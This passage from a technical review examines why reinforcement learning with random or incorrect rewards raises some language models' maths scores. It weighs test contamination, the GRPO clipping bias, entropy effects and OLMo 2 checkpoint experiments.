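This is causal evidence that the neurons affect the answers, but the effect is small compared with the 24 points that wrong labels added in Shao and colleagues' experiments. The selection also favored neurons that promote the tokens of the correct answer, and strengthening such neurons might raise accuracy even on problems the model had never seen. The lack of a consistent effect on the clean test counts against this, though the clean problems were also harder.

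One response is difficult to explain without memory. The problem asks for the infinite sum of F_{n+1}/(F_n F_{n+2}), where F_n is the nth Fibonacci number. Each term equals 1/F_n − 1/F_{n+2}, so all but 1/F_1 + 1/F_2 cancels and the correct answer is 2. With the selected neurons amplified, the model wrote a program and predicted running totals that passed 2 and reached 2.519. It then wrote that the totals were approaching 2 and gave 2 as its answer. The totals contradict this answer, so the model probably didn't derive it from them.

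A more selective version of the intervention gives a rough idea of how common this is. Yan and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise prompts that seemed to trigger memory, and suppressed the relevant neurons only for those prompts. They applied it to 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. The classifier flagged 79 of them, so the intervention left the other 49 alone. Suppression made 19 of the 79 answers wrong, equivalent to 3.8 points on the full test. The other 60 stayed correct, either because they didn't depend on memory or because the model could still recall them another way.

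Accuracy on the newer tests hardly changed, but the classifier flagged none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems or the 100 LiveMathBench problems, so the model ran as usual on both tests. These results show that the classifier treats the newer tests differently from MATH-500, but not that accuracy on the newer tests would hold steady under suppression.

### Deciding which problems are memorised

All these experiments depend on how Yan and colleagues separate memorised problems from the rest. They treat MATH-500 and Minerva Math as contaminated and LiveMathBench as clean. Within each test, they label a problem leaked if the model got it wrong before spurious training and right afterwards, and stable if the model got it right both times.

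This classification assumes much of what the experiments are supposed to show. A problem counts as leaked if training helped for any reason, including better formatting, finishing within the length limit or switching to code. A problem that the model remembered perfectly from the start counts as stable, because the model would answer it correctly both before and after training. The classes also depend on how the researchers test the model. In the reset experiments, the untrained model scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 problems, although it had answered those problems wrongly when they were classified and should have scored close to zero.

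On LiveMathBench, training improved performance on largely the same problems whether the reward was correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues conclude that those gains came from formatting and existing abilities. The same factors could also explain many of the gains on MATH-500, which they attribute to memory.

Some of their evidence doesn't rest on these classes alone. After training with spurious rewards, the model could reproduce more of the missing text of newly solved problems on the contaminated tests, but not on LiveMathBench. A more direct test would use Wu and colleagues' audit to divide MATH-500 into problems whose missing text the untrained model can reproduce and problems whose text it can't, then compare how much random rewards help on each group. If retrieval explains the gains, they should be concentrated in the first group, even after allowing for differences in difficulty.

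### Changing the numbers or the story

Changing the numbers in a familiar problem can also show whether a model is recalling the answer or calculating it. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps its accuracy when they do this to common benchmark problems. A model that had stored only the answers would get the changed problems wrong. For example, the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in the distance problem described earlier are 3√13 apart, but moving the second point to (−4, 2) makes the distance 10.

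When Shao and colleagues rewrote the problems with a different story but kept the mathematics the same, the model stopped using code, so its choice of method seems to depend on familiar wording. They conjecture that its pretraining data included many solutions with code. If so, the model could have learned a procedure that works for new numbers but uses it only for certain kinds of question.

This is compatible with contamination. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen, after completing test problems from memory, wrote solutions containing Python code, and they suspect that its training data included the problems with detailed solutions. A model trained on the test problems and many similar ones could remember some answers and calculate others. The results with changed numbers show that the model can do more than recite before random-reward training, but they don't show which of the problems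 it newly solves afterward it remembers and which it works out.

### Gains without clear signs of leakage

The results on Minerva Math are hard to reconcile with the claim that contamination explains most of the gains. Yan and colleagues chose this test because it and MATH-500 showed the largest changes under spurious training. Yet when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it completed only 1 of 272. If that audit is right, a spurious reward produced a large gain on a test that had barely leaked. An exact-match audit can miss problems that the model saw in different words, and Yan and colleagues report that the model was better at completing newly solved Minerva problems after training. Either they are wrong to classify the test as contaminated, or the audit misses a good deal of contamination.

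Other experiments avoid the uncertainty about Qwen's training data. Gao and colleagues pretrained a model without the test problems, and it still improved with entropy minimization, but that result doesn't show whether random rewards would also help.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests random rewards on OLMo 2, whose training data is public. It trains two checkpoints, one from pretraining and one from mid-training, on the same responses and random rewards, so any difference in results must come from what each checkpoint had already learned. The results did differ over 16 paired runs of 500 updates each. What the checkpoints had learned could include general problem-solving habits as well as particular problems.

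## Does the training algorithm itself push the model toward its habits?

Useful habits and remembered answers could explain why a model has something to gain from training, but not why random rewards would produce that gain, since a coin flip rewards a program, a solution in words and a remembered answer equally often. Shao and colleagues argue that the clipping rule in GRPO pushes the model toward whatever it already tends to write. Chen and colleagues disagree, because their models often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Both groups' results suggest that clipping makes a model more confident under random rewards, but it is much less clear that this raises accuracy.

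### Why coin flips should cancel out

The advantages in a group always sum to zero. Since the coin-flip reward doesn't depend on what a rollout contains, every rollout in the group has the same expected advantage, which must therefore be zero. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this, because it rescales every advantage in the group by the same factor.

Without clipping, a token contributes ρA to the objective, where ρ is its probability ratio and A is the advantage of its rollout. The gradient of this contribution, written A∇ρ, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises it fastest. Because the coin flip is independent of the text, the average gradient is

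$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla_\theta\rho]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\rho]=0$$

Individual updates still change the model. If 10 of 16 rollouts contain code and happen to get higher rewards on average than the other 6, the update makes code more likely. But the opposite set of coin flips is equally likely and would reverse every advantage. Training on coin flips should therefore be a random walk with no preferred direction, at least to first order (counting only effects proportional to the step size). *STARE* (2026) derives a similar result for entropy. Without clipping, the first-order change in entropy at each token is the advantage multiplied by a function of the token's probability, so it also averages to zero under random rewards.

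### How clipping breaks the balance

The developers of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, had already suspected that clipping favors likely tokens under ordinary rewards. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Nathan Lambert, a coauthor of *Spurious Rewards*, quotes their argument that the upper limit leaves likely tokens plenty of room to become more likely but restricts increases for unlikely ones.

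Shao and colleagues work out what clipping does when the reward is random. Clipping sets the gradient A∇ρ to zero once the ratio passes 1 + ε in a rollout with a positive advantage, or falls below 1 − ε in one with a negative advantage. Let μ be the probability of a positive advantage multiplied by the average size of a positive advantage. Because advantages average to zero, the negative ones contribute exactly −μ. Averaging over the coin flips then gives

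$$\mathbb{E}_A[\text{gradient}]=\begin{cases}+\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho<1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{if }1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le 1+\varepsilon\\ -\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

One inequality in the paper's intermediate steps is misprinted, but the result is correct. For 16 fair coin flips, μ is about 0.48.

Between the limits, rewards and penalties cancel on average. Above the upper limit, penalized rollouts still contribute but rewarded ones don't, so the average push is downward. Below the lower limit, the reverse holds and the average push is upward. This calculation assumes that a rollout's coin flip is unrelated to its ratio. That is at least roughly true in Shao and colleagues' set-up, because each rollout is used in only one of the eight updates, and any earlier change in its ratio comes from updates on other rollouts.

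The effect described so far only pulls the model back toward the old model. The preference for habits comes from where the limits are, which the next table shows for ε = 0.2.

| Probability when sampled | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |

Clipping pushes a token with a probability of 0.50 back once it leaves the range from 0.40 to 0.60. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can push the token up but never down. The same is true of every token above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Shao and colleagues argue that a token at 0.02 is much more likely to be pushed down because its range is narrow. That part of their argument is incomplete, because the lower limit is just as close as the upper one and pushes the token up.

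### Runs without clipping

If clipping causes the gains from random rewards, removing it should end them. Shao and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in three ways. They deleted clipping from the code, used all 1,024 rollouts in a single update, or generated only 128 rollouts at a time so that one update used them all. The last two methods leave clipping in the code, but it has no effect when there is one update per batch.

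With clipping, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose during training, along with code reasoning and accuracy. Without it, the average probability stayed roughly constant, and code reasoning and accuracy did not reliably increase over about 650 steps. Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with several random seeds. In their slides, they summarize the outcome without clipping as "little or no improvement observed on average".

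The three methods don't provide equally strong evidence. Changing the batch sizes kept accuracy stable, but after 200 steps those models had received only as many updates as an ordinary run receives in 25. Coin-flip rewards are slow to work even with clipping, so the lack of improvement may reflect too little training. Deleting clipping from the code is a fairer comparison because it kept the number of updates the same. The results then varied widely between seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy. Clipping therefore isn't necessary for a large gain, though it may make one more likely.

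### Other algorithms and a problem without language

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) compared whole algorithms in *Heuristics Considered Harmful*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems with four methods. The simplest, RLOO, compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts for the same problem. It uses neither clipping nor division by the standard deviation:

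$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\left(r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j\right)$$

The second method, REBEL, takes two responses to the same problem and adjusts the model so that the difference between their changes in log-probability matches the difference between their rewards. The other two methods, PPO and GRPO, both use clipping.

Under RLOO and REBEL, accuracy stayed flat with random rewards and rose with correct ones. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably even with random rewards. GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another, so it doesn't reliably strengthen good habits. Oertell and colleagues attribute these changes to shortcuts such as clipping and normalization, which can make an algorithm depart from the true gradient. With coin-flip rewards, GRPO's advantages still average to zero after normalization, so normalization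 can't cause an average drift, and clipping is the likelier cause.

They also tested GRPO on a two-armed bandit, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses between two options and receives a reward. Both options had the same average reward. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, did not shift toward either option, while GRPO shifted toward whichever one it was more likely to choose at the start. This is good evidence for a bias in the algorithm, since a bandit involves no test problems to memorize and no habits from pretraining.

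A short calculation shows how clipping could cause this drift and supplies the missing step in the argument about unlikely tokens. Suppose option A starts with probability 0.7 and option B with 0.3. With ε at 0.2, B's limits are 0.24 and 0.36, which it reaches before A reaches its own. Clipping therefore starts to limit further change when A rises to 0.76 or falls to 0.64.

These limits are equally far from 0.7 as probabilities, but training adjusts the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In log-odds, A can rise by 0.305 before clipping stops it but can fall by only 0.272. If random updates move the log-odds up and down equally, clipping therefore stops A's falls sooner than its rises, and A gains on average. If both options start at 0.5, the two distances are equal and neither option gains on average.

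### Is the bias too small to matter?

Chen and colleagues accept that the upper limit treats likely and unlikely tokens differently, but argue that it acts too rarely to teach the model anything. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin flips, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and the average was about 0.1%. They compare the unclipped objective for a rollout, N, with the correction made by the upper limit, C:

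$$N=\sum_t \rho_t A,\qquad C=\sum_{t:\,\rho_t>1+\varepsilon}(1+\varepsilon-\rho_t)\,A$$

For responses of 4,096 tokens, groups of 16 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, they calculate that the average absolute value of N is at least 17.15 times that of C.

This bound is weaker evidence than it looks because it ignores signs, and a bias depends on them. N can be large for any one rollout and still average to zero over the coin flips, but the actual correction doesn't cancel in the same way because GRPO applies the upper limit only when the advantage is positive. The bound also compares values of the objective, while training follows its gradient.

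The number also depends heavily on Chen and colleagues' assumption that no token has a probability below one in a million. If the smallest probability were one in ten million, their formula would give a negative lower bound, and we could conclude nothing from it about the relative sizes. Many tokens in a language model's vocabulary are less likely than that in a given context.

A small bias could matter because consistent moves add up faster than random ones, which partly cancel out. Suppose each update moves the model 17 units at random, forward or backward along a line, and 1 unit consistently forward. After n updates, the random moves typically add up to 17√n units and the consistent ones to n units, so the two are equal after 289 updates. Shao and colleagues' 300 training steps contain 2,400 updates, over which the consistent moves would add up to 2,400 units and the random ones typically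 to about 833.

If the random part were 100 times larger than the bias, the figures would be 2,400 for the bias and about 4,900 for the random part, so chance would dominate. A ratio of 17 doesn't rule out Shao and colleagues' explanation, but the calculation doesn't support it either, because nobody has measured the true ratio for a habit such as code reasoning.

Chen and colleagues' training runs are a more serious challenge to the idea that clipping causes the gains. Accuracy on MATH-500 often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also tightened the clipping limit ε from 0.2 to 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs at each setting. Some runs still failed, and the successful ones ended near 70% at every value of ε, although we might expect tighter limits to help more if clipping caused the gains.

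That figure is close to the 72% that the untrained model scores without its chat template, so the successful runs may only have adapted to the template.

### What clipping does to confidence

Clipping does seem to affect entropy. In Chen and colleagues' runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy steadily fell with clipping and could rise without it. Their theory explains the rise by including effects that depend on the square of the step size η. Without clipping, the expected change in entropy from one update is approximately

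$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H]\approx-\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,\Phi\,\eta^2$$

where Φ depends on how unevenly the model spreads its probability. For a choice between two responses with probabilities β and 1 − β,

$$\Phi=1+(1-2\beta)\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

Φ is positive when β lies between about 0.176 and 0.824, so random updates lower entropy on average in that range and raise it outside. At β = 0.5, for example, the entropy is 0.693, and moving the log-odds by 0.5 in either direction lowers it to 0.663. At β = 0.9, the entropy is 0.325, and the same two moves give 0.236 and 0.431, which average 0.333, slightly higher than before. Random updates therefore tend to make a model near even odds more confident, but they tend to reduce confidence that is already very high.

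Chen and colleagues estimated Φ for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 training problems, using 64 responses to each. Φ was negative for 358 of the problems, which is consistent with the rise in entropy without clipping. Upper clipping adds another term to the formula, and this term lowers entropy when clipping is frequent and strong enough.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also links clipping to entropy, finding that the lower clipping limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it. Removing clipping altogether therefore removes two opposing effects. The paper's experiments include three runs with random rewards on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, and others with true rewards on a 3-billion-parameter model. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) also concludes that clipping favors increases in probability, even when the reward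 gives little guidance. It adds that GRPO spreads this effect widely because every token in a rollout shares the same advantage.

*POPE* (2026) reports the reverse case with true rewards. On hard problems, raising the upper limit allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens in the model's rare correct solutions. Some of these tokens, such as "Wait", tend to come before uncertain passages, and entropy rose uncontrollably.

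But lower entropy does not reliably mean higher accuracy. Chen and colleagues saw accuracy improve both when entropy fell and when it rose. They then replaced the DeepScaleR problems with harder ones from past AIME contests. With clipping, entropy fell, but accuracy fluctuated without much improvement. Without clipping, entropy rose, and some runs improved while others got worse. If Shao and colleagues are right, the result must depend on which habits the model becomes more confident in.

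Clipping also serves its original purpose of keeping training stable. When a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions was trained with random rewards and no clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. But around step 150, its gradients became extremely large and its accuracy collapsed. The result of comparing average accuracy with and without clipping can therefore depend on when the researchers stop training.

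### Why the experiments disagree

Chen and colleagues set out to copy most of Shao and colleagues' settings. Both groups trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR with 16 rollouts per problem, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, an ε of 0.2 and no penalty for drifting from the original model. The table shows the remaining details and the results.

| | Shao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
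| Software | Evaluation based on OpenRLHF | verl |
| Prompt | Qwen's default | verl's default |
| Runs per setting | Several | Six |
| Updates per batch of rollouts | 8, or 1 where they changed the batch sizes | More than one, since clipping took effect |
| Accuracy with clipping | Rises consistently | Rises in some runs, falls in others |
| Accuracy without clipping | No average gain, but large gains in some runs | Often rises |

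Chen and colleagues suspect the prompt is the cause. They write that Shao and colleagues left out the usual instruction to put the answer in a box, but Shao and colleagues list it in their default prompt. The instruction's wording or placement may still differ, which matters because this model's starting score depends heavily on the prompt.

Oertell and colleagues' set-up differs more. Chen and colleagues report that Oertell's team limited responses to 1,024 tokens, used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ and a batch size of 64 instead of 128, and trained on MATH instead of DeepScaleR. The learning rate was five times lower than Chen's, which makes each random step smaller and could help explain why RLOO stayed flat while Chen's unclipped GRPO often improved. The short limit would also cut off more of the long, repetitive responses that the untrained model tends to write.

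Chance could also explain much of the disagreement. Suppose that, without clipping, half of all possible runs would improve. A group that made six runs would have a 34% chance of seeing at least four improve and the same chance of seeing two or fewer improve, so two groups with identical settings could easily reach opposite conclusions.

### An experiment that could decide

A better test would compare four versions of GRPO in the same software: with both limits, only the upper limit, only the lower limit, and neither. Each version would need the same prompt, eight updates per batch and several times more than six seeds. A cap on the overall size of each update could prevent gradients from exploding in the unclipped runs without favoring particular tokens. If Shao and colleagues are right, the versions with an upper limit should gain more on average in both code reasoning and accuracy. If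 Chen and colleagues are right, the versions should differ in entropy but not consistently in accuracy.

Researchers could also measure the bias directly, without a long training run. They could take one saved model and one batch of rollouts, apply the eight updates with a set of coin-flip rewards, then repeat the updates from the same saved model with every flip reversed. Without clipping, the first-order effects of the two sets would largely cancel. Researchers could repeat this with many sets of flips, with and without clipping, to measure how far clipping moves the model toward code on average and how that compares with the random movement.

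A simpler possibility is that the chat template's effect on the model is easy to disrupt, even with random changes to the weights. A control without rewards could test this by making random changes of the same size as those from training. If accuracy also rose to about 70%, neither clipping nor reinforcement learning would be needed to explain the gain.

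## Why do some models improve and others not?

Coin-flip rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by more than 20 points but did little for OLMo 2 or Llama models. Shao and colleagues trained all of them in the same way, so the algorithm alone can't explain the difference. Several groups have tried to work out which differences in the models' earlier training matter. Their experiments suggest that even accurate rewards help only if the model already has some ability. Large gains from random rewards seem to require more preparation and a lot of luck. In the most detailed experiments, more than half of the random-reward runs made the model worse, even at the stage of training when a few runs improved it greatly.

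### How well the model already fits the task

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues propose that the surprising results appear where a model is already good at the task. They call this model-task alignment and measure it with pass@k. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, they estimate its pass@k as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and average this over all problems. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k answers that contain no correct one. With 4 correct answers among 16, pass@8 is 1 − 495/12,870, or about 0.96.

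Pass@k can distinguish models that score the same on single attempts. Suppose one model solves every problem in 30% of its attempts, and another always solves the same 30% of problems and never solves the others. Both score 30% on a single attempt, but pass@16 is over 99% for the first model and 30% for the second. Sharpening could raise the first model's score to nearly 100% if its correct answers are also its most frequent ones, but it would not improve the second model's score.

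Wu, Wang and colleagues used several kinds of reward to train Qwen2.5-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems from DeepScaleR and logic puzzles from SynLogic. They also tested the models on BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks, and on KOR-Bench, whose questions supply their own rules so that outside knowledge helps little. The table gives accuracy on some of these tests and the researchers' judgement of how well each model fits the task. Operation and Counterfactual are parts of KOR-Bench.

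| Model and test | Fit | Before | Correct reward | Random reward | Incorrect reward | Format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | Strong | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 57.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen, Operation | Strong | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 60.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | Strong | 17.2% | 79.6% | 30.8% | 12.8% | 21.6% |
| Qwen, BBH | Weak | 45.2% | 62.7% | 32.7% | 30.3% | 44.4% |
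| Qwen, SynLogic | Weak | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | Weak | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 26.4% | 31.5% |
| Llama, Operation | Strong | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| Llama, Counterfactual | Strong | 86.4% | 88.8% | 87.2% | 83.2% | 85.6% |
| Llama, SynLogic | Weak | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Llama's 8.8-point gain on Operation from random rewards is the most informative result, because it shows that such gains are not limited to Qwen models or to mathematics. Memorization of the test is an unlikely cause, since neither model completed any Operation question word for word when the researchers repeated the partial-prompt audit described earlier. They conclude that contamination isn't necessary for spurious rewards to work.

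The other results in the table match the proposal less well. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on SynLogic by 8.7 points despite a weak fit, and incorrect rewards lowered its score on Counterfactual despite a strong one. The definition also sets no cutoff between strong and weak. Qwen's fit counts as weak on BBH, where the model starts at 45.2%, and strong on Counterfactual, where it starts at 17.2%. Pass@k could justify these categories, but they can't be predicted from the starting scores.

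Pass@k also doesn't show why a model is inconsistent. A model that always reasons correctly but boxes its answer half the time has the same pass@k as one that always boxes its answer but reasons correctly half the time. This distinction matters for Qwen's results on MATH-500. After training with any of the three uninformative rewards, Qwen scored below the 67.6% that the untrained model scores without a chat template.

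Training on the majority answer followed a similar pattern. After 30 steps on the test questions, Llama rose from 60.4% to 83.6% on Operation, while Qwen rose only from 1.5% to 1.8% on SynLogic. Llama also gained 8.7 points on MATH-500, where its fit was supposed to be weak. Fit therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and majority-vote rewards, which carry some information, can work with a weaker fit than random rewards can.

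The researchers also trained only on incorrect rollouts, so the updates could only make wrong answers less likely. On MATH-500, this took Qwen to 68.7%, close to the 71.0% it reached with ordinary training. On SynLogic, its score stayed at 1.5%, while training only on correct rollouts raised it to 24.8%. A likely reason is that the probability taken from a wrong answer goes to the other answers the model was already likely to give. In a familiar subject, these often include the right answer, but on an unfamiliar puzzle they are usually wrong too.

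### Do stronger models lose less to wrong rewards?

Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why stronger models might benefit more. Suppose that n of the G rollouts in a group are correct. With accurate rewards, the correct rollouts' rewards would exceed the group's mean by a total of n(1 − n/G). If the coin flips reward f incorrect rollouts and deny g correct ones, this total falls by

$$\Delta=\frac{n}{G}\,f+\Big(1-\frac{n}{G}\Big)g$$

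On average, a fair coin rewards half of the incorrect rollouts and denies half of the correct ones, so the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

Chen and colleagues argue that this loss shrinks as a model gets more rollouts right, which makes improvement more likely. But it shrinks only once more than half of the rollouts are correct. In groups of 16, the expected loss is 3 with 4 correct rollouts, rises to 4 with 8 correct, and falls back to 3 with 12 correct.

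A more basic limitation is that the formula can't explain why accuracy would rise. The expected loss, n(G − n)/G, equals n(1 − n/G), the total advantage that accurate rewards would have given the correct rollouts. Coin-flip rewards therefore remove all of that signal on average, whether the model is strong or weak, and the formula measures only how much there was to lose.

Chen and colleagues also show that in a strong model, most of the loss comes from groups where denied correct rollouts outnumber rewarded incorrect ones, which they take as a sign that the errors are less harmful. But the two kinds of error also differ in how much loss each one adds. If 12 of 16 rollouts are correct, a coin flip on average denies reward to 6 correct rollouts, each adding a loss of 0.25, and rewards 2 incorrect ones, each adding 0.75. Each kind of error therefore accounts for 1.5 of the total loss of 3,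 and the split is equal whatever the number of correct rollouts.

The model better explains why training is smoother for accurate language models. The variance of the loss is n(G − n)/(4G), which is 1 when 8 of 16 rollouts are correct and about 0.23 when 15 are. This fits the observation that language models starting near 50% accuracy fluctuate more than those starting near 70%. The formula also implies that a language model with only 1 correct rollout in 16 should be as steady as one with 15.

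Stronger models improved more often in Chen and colleagues' experiments. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions gained about as much from random rewards as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less. Training on past AIME problems had not clearly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the Llama model and QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, improved steadily early in training on those problems.

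Chen and colleagues overstate the evidence from these runs that the gains extend beyond contaminated Qwen models. They write that the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, but in an appendix they describe the Llama and QwQ families as uncontaminated. QwQ also comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, so it isn't an independent family. Both models write long solutions, and the experiments limited responses to 8,192 tokens, so learning to finish sooner could account for part of their gains.

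### One model at 37 points in its development

Models from different families differ in data, design and size at once, so comparing them can't show which of these differences matter. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Yu Mao and colleagues instead compared OLMo 2 7B with earlier versions of itself. They used 25 checkpoints from pretraining and 12 from mid-training, all with the same architecture and number of parameters.

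The researchers generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and kept 200 for testing. At each of 500 training steps, the model wrote four responses of up to 96 tokens to one problem, and the algorithm updated the model once. They trained each checkpoint four times with correct rewards and eight times with rewards decided by coin flips. The table shows the checkpoints they use to illustrate what they see as three stages of development.

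| Checkpoint | Stage | Accuracy before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards | Best random run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens | Dormant | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 | 2.0% |
| End of pretraining, 3,896 billion tokens | Receptive | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 | 13.0% |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | Autodidactic (self-taught) | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 | 77.5% |

The early checkpoint learned almost nothing, even from correct rewards. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining learned well from correct rewards but not from random ones. Of the eight random-reward runs that started from a checkpoint soon after mid-training began, four ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four between 2.5% and 17.5%.

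OLMo 2's mid-training data plausibly explains the change. It deliberately included grade-school word problems with solutions, the same type as in the test. The test problems were newly generated, so the model can't simply have memorised their answers, but its training had covered the procedures. The rest of the data mixture and the learning-rate schedule changed at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show that the word problems were the cause.

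A checkpoint's accuracy before reinforcement learning was a poor predictor of how much it would improve. The checkpoints at 462 billion and 839 billion tokens both started at 3.5%. With correct rewards, the earlier one ended between 3.5% and 8.5% in its four runs, and the later one between 16.5% and 55.0%. The later checkpoint had developed something useful that didn't show up in its most likely answers. Pass@k might have detected it, since the researchers matched the two checkpoints only on greedy accuracy.

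### Average runs and best runs

The "autodidactic" stage looks much less distinct in the averages. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. The average over all twelve was about 3.7 points, slightly less than the 4.3 points at the end of pretraining. Only about 40 of the 96 mid-training runs ended above their checkpoint's starting score.

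Mid-training mainly made extreme outcomes possible. None of the 200 random-reward runs from pretraining checkpoints ended at 50% accuracy or more, compared with 15 of the 96 from mid-training checkpoints. Another 20 mid-training runs reached 50% at some point but ended below it. Random rewards could greatly improve these models, but they did nothing to maintain the improvement.

Chance also makes individual checkpoints hard to compare. The checkpoint with the best mean gain, +26.8 points, comes only 8 billion training tokens before the one with the worst. The best mean is an average of eight scores that vary so widely that its standard error is about 12 points. The evidence that large gains became possible during mid-training is therefore stronger than the evidence for ranking one mid-training checkpoint above another.

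Mao and colleagues define "reachability" as the highest expected performance that further training can achieve from a given starting point, within fixed limits on the training. The relevant estimate is therefore the mean over many runs. But several of their prominent results, including the contrast between 8.5% and 55%, are the best of four or eight runs. The best score tends to rise with the number of runs, and identifying the best run requires the correct answers. The researchers also chose their settings after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs, of which only about 11% showed a gain.

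The results also depend on how answers were scored. The models were told to end with a line giving a number after a special marker, but the main scoring program also accepted answers in other forms and, if it found none, used the last number in the response. When the researchers accepted only the requested line, all 15 high-scoring runs fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero. The models had become better at producing the right number without learning the requested format.

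OLMo 2 may have improved with random rewards by learning to stop after answering. Before reinforcement learning, some models in the study answered a question and then wrote another one, so the grading program could mistake a number in the second question for the answer. For one checkpoint of the newer OLMo 3, cutting off the response where a new question or paragraph began raised the starting score from 15.5% to 53%. If OLMo 2 also kept writing after its answer, a random-reward run could have raised its score a good deal just by ending that. The researchers didn't have the trained models' complete outputs, so they couldn't apply the same correction to the scores from before and after training.

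### The same responses for two learners

In ordinary training, a better model also learns from better responses, because it generates them itself. Mao and colleagues ran the paired experiment mentioned earlier to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the responses. They used the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training one, and trained both on the same responses, generated by one of the two. The table summarises 16 runs for each combination of trained checkpoint and response source.

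| Source of the responses | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from both sets of responses. Within each set, both models had the same number of incorrect responses rewarded by chance, so Chen and colleagues' count of reward errors can't explain the difference in their gains.

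The comparison using the mid-training responses is more convincing than the one using the pretraining responses. With the pretraining responses, the run that ended at 80.0% gained 66.5 points, which accounts for about 4.2 points of the 4.5-point mean gain. The other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average, slightly less than the pretraining checkpoint did, so a single lucky run could account for the difference. With the mid-training responses, removing the best run still leaves a mean gain of nearly 12 points, so the learner's own state clearly mattered there.

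### Prompts without a problem in them

If random rewards work by reinforcing useful habits by chance, the training problems may hardly matter, as long as they make the model use those habits. Mao and colleagues tested this on the last mid-training checkpoint, which started at 20.5%. They replaced the arithmetic problems in the training prompts but always tested the model on real arithmetic problems. The unrelated questions in the next table came from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and contained no digits.

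| Training prompt | Runs | Mean final accuracy | Best | Gained more than 10 points | Ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and arithmetic problem | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction and problem with its words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Instruction and unrelated question | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
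| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

The instruction told the model to solve the mathematics problem, show its reasoning and put the answer on the last line. In one training run where random tokens followed the instruction instead of a problem, accuracy on real arithmetic rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every check in all 32 runs.

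The instruction probably makes the model write something like a solution, so random updates change how it writes solutions. These changes can help or hurt, and in these experiments they hurt more often. With the instruction and random tokens, the mean score ended 3 points below where it started. Runs with real arithmetic problems had the lowest mean, and almost half of them ended at 5% or below.

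The difference in large gains could be due to chance. If four such gains fell at random among the 64 random-token runs, all four would land in the same condition about 11% of the time. The difference in spread is much clearer. Of the 32 runs with the instruction, 12 either gained more than 10 points or ended at 5% or below, while none of the 32 runs without it did either.

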